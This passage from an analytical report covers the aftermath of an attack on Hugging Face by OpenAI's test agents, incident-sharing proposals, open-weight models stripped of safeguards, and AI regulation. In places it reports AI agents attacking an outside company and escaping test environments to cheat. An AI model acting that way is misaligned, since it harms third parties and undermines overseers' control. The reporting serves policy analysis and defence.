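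The incident's effect on the pause is harder to determine. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards to the incident and, "separately", to the capabilities of Astra, which it thought might be dangerous enough in cybersecurity to reach its "Critical" level. It does not say how long it would have paused for either reason alone.

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. California had also just sued the company. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", so the lawsuit did not depend on that attack alone.

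The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat, and that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR used the publicity to argue that companies should log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. METR already had the evidence for this proposal, and the attack on Hugging Face gave it a well-known example.

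### When safety filters refuse a defender

Hugging Face drew a second lesson from using AI to analyse the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models over the internet to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, while Hugging Face says such work would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in the log left its systems.

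Making a text-only filter more accurate cannot solve this problem, because an attacker and an investigator may send exactly the same code. The provider also needs to know who is sending it. Suppose a hosted model receives 1,000 such requests, 900 from security teams and 100 from criminals. If its filter blocks 95% of them, it stops 95 requests from criminals and 855 from security teams.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme lets approved defenders use its models for security work. On 21 July, within five days of the complaint, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had added Hugging Face to the scheme and encouraged other defenders to apply. The scheme helps only organisations that OpenAI has approved, so a company that first applies during an attack may be too late. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users still have to send it sensitive data.

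Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, warning defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A security team could follow this advice by testing a hosted model, a local one or both, but many small companies lack the hardware to run a large model locally. Readers commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about how much of a burden this would be.

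Others have given open models a larger role in the episode than Hugging Face did. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* claims that GLM-5.2 helped "contain the intrusion", and Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports that Hugging Face switched to open models and stopped the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with reconstructing what the agents did and which credentials they touched. That may have helped with containment, but the company describes closing the weaknesses and rebuilding its machines as separate work. It also wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

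The main reply is that an open-weight model gives attackers the same freedom. Nvidia accepts that people can weaken such a model's safeguards or use it for cyberattacks, but argues that closed models carry similar risks and that defenders gain more from openness. The July attack does little to settle the matter. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse so that it could measure their abilities. When Hugging Face complained that the attacker was bound by no usage policy, it wrongly suspected either an open-weight model or a hosted model tricked into ignoring its rules. A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented the attack, and would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate.

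But OpenAI could stop its tests and lock away the model once it understood what had happened, which is impossible with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a criminal could then run an open one with no provider watching for unusual activity. Verified access looks better for the most dangerous abilities. A local model is still valuable for work such as reading logs, where a defender needs speed and privacy more than the strongest model.

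The choice of GLM-5.2 was also awkward for both sides of the argument. Its developer, Zhipu, had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul by December 2025, so Hugging Face got help from a company with less published safety policy than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet Engadget reported that the Trump administration was considering a broad ban on Chinese open models, which could have left American defenders without GLM-5.2.

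### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance within ten days of OpenAI's admission. Engadget counted 27 founding members, and according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, there were more than 120 members by 4 August. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. Members include Hugging Face, Cohere, EleutherAI, G42, Mistral and Naver, as well as much larger firms such as Microsoft and Amazon.

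The alliance wants to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. It also wants governments to treat open models as useful for defence and to avoid blanket restrictions on them. Hugging Face's experience gave this campaign a persuasive example, but the political aim makes it hard to attribute the alliance to the attack alone. IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* reports that some members had already signed an open letter about possible bans on open-weight models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the company was trying to "get ahead of the conversation" about regulation, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Nvidia also sells the chips that many people use to run open models.

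Many of the tools that Nvidia presents as contributions to the alliance came from individual members. Some are older than the alliance, including Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Hugging Face's Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without letting them run code. Newer contributions include NOOA, Nvidia's research software for making agents easier to test and audit, and Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral released on 4 August. Nvidia's announcements describe what these tools do but contain little about who has adopted them. Uber reports that its monitoring software handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, but this appears to be Uber's own use.

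The alliance's most distinctive joint product is a proposal for sharing incidents, called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange). Hugging Face helped to draft it with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Under the draft:

1. A company would confidentially report an AI security incident or a near miss.
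2. SAFE would promptly tell any organisations affected.
3. Reviewers would look for causes in the model, its safeguards, the surrounding software and the people operating it.
4. SAFE would publish practical recommendations and, where appropriate, tests that other companies could run.

SAFE could collect near misses like the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. Companies may report more if they can do so in confidence, but that is a different incentive from the one that worked in July, when public disclosure put pressure on OpenAI to explain itself. A confidential scheme would need to publish enough for outsiders to see whether the same failures keep happening.

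SAFE was published as a draft for comment on 4 August, and in early September it was still the only proposal on the website for the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* campaign. It is too early to measure compliance with SAFE or its effects. Its reach would be limited if the leading closed-model developers stayed out, and Tech.eu reported on 9 October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members.

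Reports that OpenAI later joined the alliance appear to be wrong, since Nvidia's membership list still did not include it on 25 October. The confusion may come from the open letter urging the White House to support open-source AI, which OpenAI and Google signed. OpenAI also works with Nvidia on OpenShell, open-source software for sandboxing agents. Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, a Romanian article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes this work and adds that OpenAI runs its own group for sharing cybersecurity information, Defense Factory. Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business support that group. Two separate networks are therefore forming, and lessons reported to one may not reach the other.

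### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Nvidia could keep that promise and still favour its own business. Hugging Face's forms and search filters already shape what developers document, and similar small choices could steer them towards Nvidia's models or software that runs best on its chips.

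The purchase also affects what Hugging Face says about safety. Later in September, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a monitoring system called Sentry. OpenShell can be adapted to other companies' chips, but Sentry is proprietary and runs only on Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face contributed a feature for detecting agents that misuse websites they have permission to visit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested with reservations that the platform would have caught OpenAI's agents before Hugging Face did. He may be right, but he had just sold his company to Nvidia, and no independent test supports the claim.

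Hugging Face's disclosure in July was useful partly because the company had little reason to protect OpenAI. Nvidia, a major investor in OpenAI according to Financiarul, will have a financial interest in how the next such disclosure affects OpenAI. Hugging Face could protect its independence by publishing rules for disclosing incidents and letting its security staff apply them without Nvidia's approval. Researchers could check whether the site keeps publishing takedown requests and treats models from Nvidia's competitors the same as Nvidia's own.

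Repeated attacks could make Hugging Face less open, whoever owns it. After the July attack, the company repaired its systems and tightened their controls, but in its disclosure it announced no new limits on who could upload or download models. If attacks became common, it would have good reason to verify uploaders' identities, restrict automated accounts or inspect files before accepting them. Large companies could handle such checks more easily than the hobbyists and small research groups that now share models there.

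Signing files would be a less restrictive step. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that he expected more open-source developers to sign their code, which would reveal later changes, as C2PA signatures do for images. A signature cannot show that the original file was safe, so a platform would still need to inspect suspicious uploads, but it could do so without making small security teams wait for approval to download a model during an attack.

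## Can smaller organisations weaken safety norms?

A small security team can download an open model during an attack, but other people can also download it, strip out its safeguards and share the result. Smaller organisations may also weaken safety norms less visibly. A developer that releases a capable model after little testing may make its rivals less willing to spend months testing theirs, and a start-up can lobby against rules that would bind the whole industry.

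### Models with their safeguards removed

Large developers usually train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo that training, and many people have published the modified models on Hugging Face, often labelled "uncensored". Three studies have counted these models: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026).

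| Study | Data up to | Model pages found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | 15,461 each, on average |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not reported |

The two download figures are hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues' average implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total, even though Lin and colleagues' data end earlier. The studies used different methods to select models, and a few popular models can raise an average considerably. One coding assistant on Lin and colleagues' list had 2.6 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some models whose makers were not trying to remove safeguards. 10a Labs used a language model to classify its search results, and nobody checked the classifications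 by hand.

Download counts also overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times. Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models in that study made up about 0.4% of those on Hugging Face.

One group of people removes models' safeguards, and a mostly different group spreads the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Other accounts repackage these models by compressing them to run on home computers, and three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Deleting an original therefore does little, because copies remain under other names. Hugging Face could reduce the supply more by acting against the busiest repackagers, but one of the three publishes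 far more ordinary models than uncensored ones, and banning it would remove those too.

Some of this work is commercial, because missing safeguards are a selling point for firms like Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, including malware generators, and the rest as ambiguous. The applications averaged about seven GitHub stars each, so most have attracted little interest. New applications became more common in mid-2025, months before a new tool made safeguards much easier to remove. 10a Labs concludes that application developers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist.

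There is much less evidence about harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. The evidence is stronger for images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

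Casper and colleagues also show why a mistake with an open-weight model is harder to correct. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because people keep their own copies.

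Removing safeguards has not ended the norm of adding them, since developers still train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. But it limits what that training can achieve, because anyone determined to misuse a model can download a version with the safeguards removed.

### Who should answer for a modified model

Suppose a three-person company adapts an open-weight model for nurses on a poisons helpline. The original model refuses questions about lethal doses, so the company retrains it to answer them. The company has weakened a safeguard for a good reason, but a poisoner could use the retrained model if it leaked.

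Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with such changes:

- **Regulate the company that modifies the model.** It might have to register, test the new version and update the documentation. A regulator could then act against it directly. But fixed costs weigh most on small firms, and the company may know too little about the original model to tell what else its retraining has weakened.
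- **Regulate the original developer.** It might have to test how its model behaves after likely modifications. Developers of large models can better afford this, but they cannot foresee every change. They also can't monitor users or withdraw access once the weights are public. A cautious developer might ban modifications altogether, and the nurses would lose their tool.
- **Rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.** This costs small firms least. But a victim would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, and courts adapt slowly.

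Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and duties on original developers to consider likely modifications. They would not add duties for those who modify models unless serious harm continued. Even then, a firm would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had other reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The helpline company could meet its duties by showing that it had contained the risk, for instance by running the model only on the nurses' computers. An anonymous account that publishes one model and disappears would be much harder to regulate.

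The European Union uses a different test, based on computing power. Under European Commission guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original (summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level.

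This rule exempts almost every small firm, but it is a poor way to catch people who remove safeguards, because removing them can take little computing power. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modification would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Retraining with 1% of the original computing power would take 10²³ operations, about one thirty-third of the threshold. The rule is better at identifying firms that have substantially rebuilt a model.

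A lower threshold would affect a lot of ordinary work. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuned models accounted for about 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. A rule covering all fine-tuned models would apply to someone adapting a model to Swahili or legal contracts as well as to someone making it more dangerous.

### When rivals publish fewer tests

A developer that skips safety testing can release its model sooner and spend less. This gives its rivals a reason to test less, though they may not act on it.

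OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a useful comparison because the company published detailed tests of them. It had delayed the release in July to do more testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes what the company did:

1. It filtered harmful material from the training data, especially on dangerous biology.
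2. It tested the larger model as it would be released.
3. It retrained private copies of that model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and tested those.
4. It asked outside experts to review its methods, and adopted some of their recommendations but not others.
5. It compared the altered model with open-weight models that were already available.

OpenAI concluded that even the altered copies did not reach its "High" level of danger. Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had also found no published biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's earlier R1 model. DeepSeek did publish some safety tests of R1 in *Nature*, but not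 until eight months after releasing the model.

Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models tested. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models did.

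These comparisons show that some developers publish much less testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Those developers may have run tests they did not publish, and the comparisons do not show that OpenAI tested less because of those developers.

The last step of OpenAI's testing is better evidence that other developers' releases can affect a frontier developer's decision. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open-weight models. It decided that it would not, partly because at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the tests. Earlier releases by other developers therefore made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify.

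That reasoning is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is already available. Repeated many times, it could permit a large increase in danger. If each developer is willing to release a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, ten releases could raise the maximum danger by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A fixed limit prevents this, and OpenAI also applied one by checking whether the altered model reached "High". Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI sets such limits itself, without outside oversight.

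Direct evidence that competition loosened a safety rule is rare, and what exists concerns competition between frontier developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but this does not show that OpenAI has loosened them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it made any pause depend on its lead over competitors. Neither change can be traced to a smaller developer.

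DeepSeek seems to have affected OpenAI's release schedule. After R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Earlier releases may leave less time for testing, but Altman did not say that OpenAI had cut any tests.

Open releases also help outsiders check models whose developers publish little. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A capable free model also gives customers an alternative to a few large suppliers.

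Such checks usually come after the release, when nobody can withdraw the model. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can also stop millions of others. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that argument overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week as criminal groups can. An organisation that takes months to fix its software benefits less from access to the same model.

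### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted from the AI Act

In 2023, as the EU negotiated its AI Act, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha opposed strict rules for the general-purpose models they were building. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products and their uses rather than the underlying models. Mistral also had political connections through one of its advisers, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister.

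That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, with no penalties at first. This matched what the two companies wanted, but the governments also had their own reason to protect national AI industries, so the overlap alone can't show how much the companies influenced them.

Lawmakers rejected the main demand in the final Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

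Smaller developers got some relief. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub had campaigned together that summer for lighter rules for open models, which Mistral also wanted. The training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also spares most small developers the heaviest duties.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while the much larger Meta refused. A company that lobbies against a rule may later agree to follow it. But signing only commits a company to the code, and by the end of 2025 Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

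### The campaign against SB 1047

The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill with many start-up founders. The investors objected to holding a developer responsible for what others did with its model, and warned that the shutdown requirement would make open releases impossible.

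Some of these warnings did not fit the version of the bill that the legislature passed in August. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It covered modified versions of those models only if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled. Few start-ups would have had duties under the bill.

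The investors still had a reasonable concern about indirect effects. The bill did not regulate start-ups that built on Meta's largest models, but they would have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing the models' weights to avoid liability. This prediction was based on Meta's incentives, and nobody could test it because the bill never became law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. It is hard to attribute the veto to the start-ups, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he had accepted several changes proposed by Anthropic, also a frontier developer, in August. The bill gained its $10 million threshold for modified models in the same month.

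Newsom's stated reason was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive models the bill covered, and that regulating only the expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security.

### Why state laws exempt small developers

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. It omits the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on disclosure. It covers only developers that train a model above a compute threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also exceed a revenue threshold. A smaller company below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about its model and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also starts from a compute threshold.

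The main argument for these exemptions is that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a company needs $2 million a year for lawyers, testers and auditors. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 20% for one earning $10 million. If both had the same duties, the larger company could afford them and might even gain as smaller competitors left the market. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating large numbers of small developers could increase market concentration in this way. Regulators would also have more companies to supervise, with too few experts to check their safety work.

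Exemptions of this kind don't weaken a norm much if small developers' models are far less dangerous. Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because the most capable models usually take the most computing power. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to what its model can do.

Both tests become less reliable as older capabilities get cheaper. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that holds, a capability that obliges a large developer to add safeguards this year could appear next year in a model from a company with no such duty.

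California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide which developers are covered. A threshold based on measured capabilities would track risk more closely than one based on revenue, but someone would first have to pay to test small developers' models.
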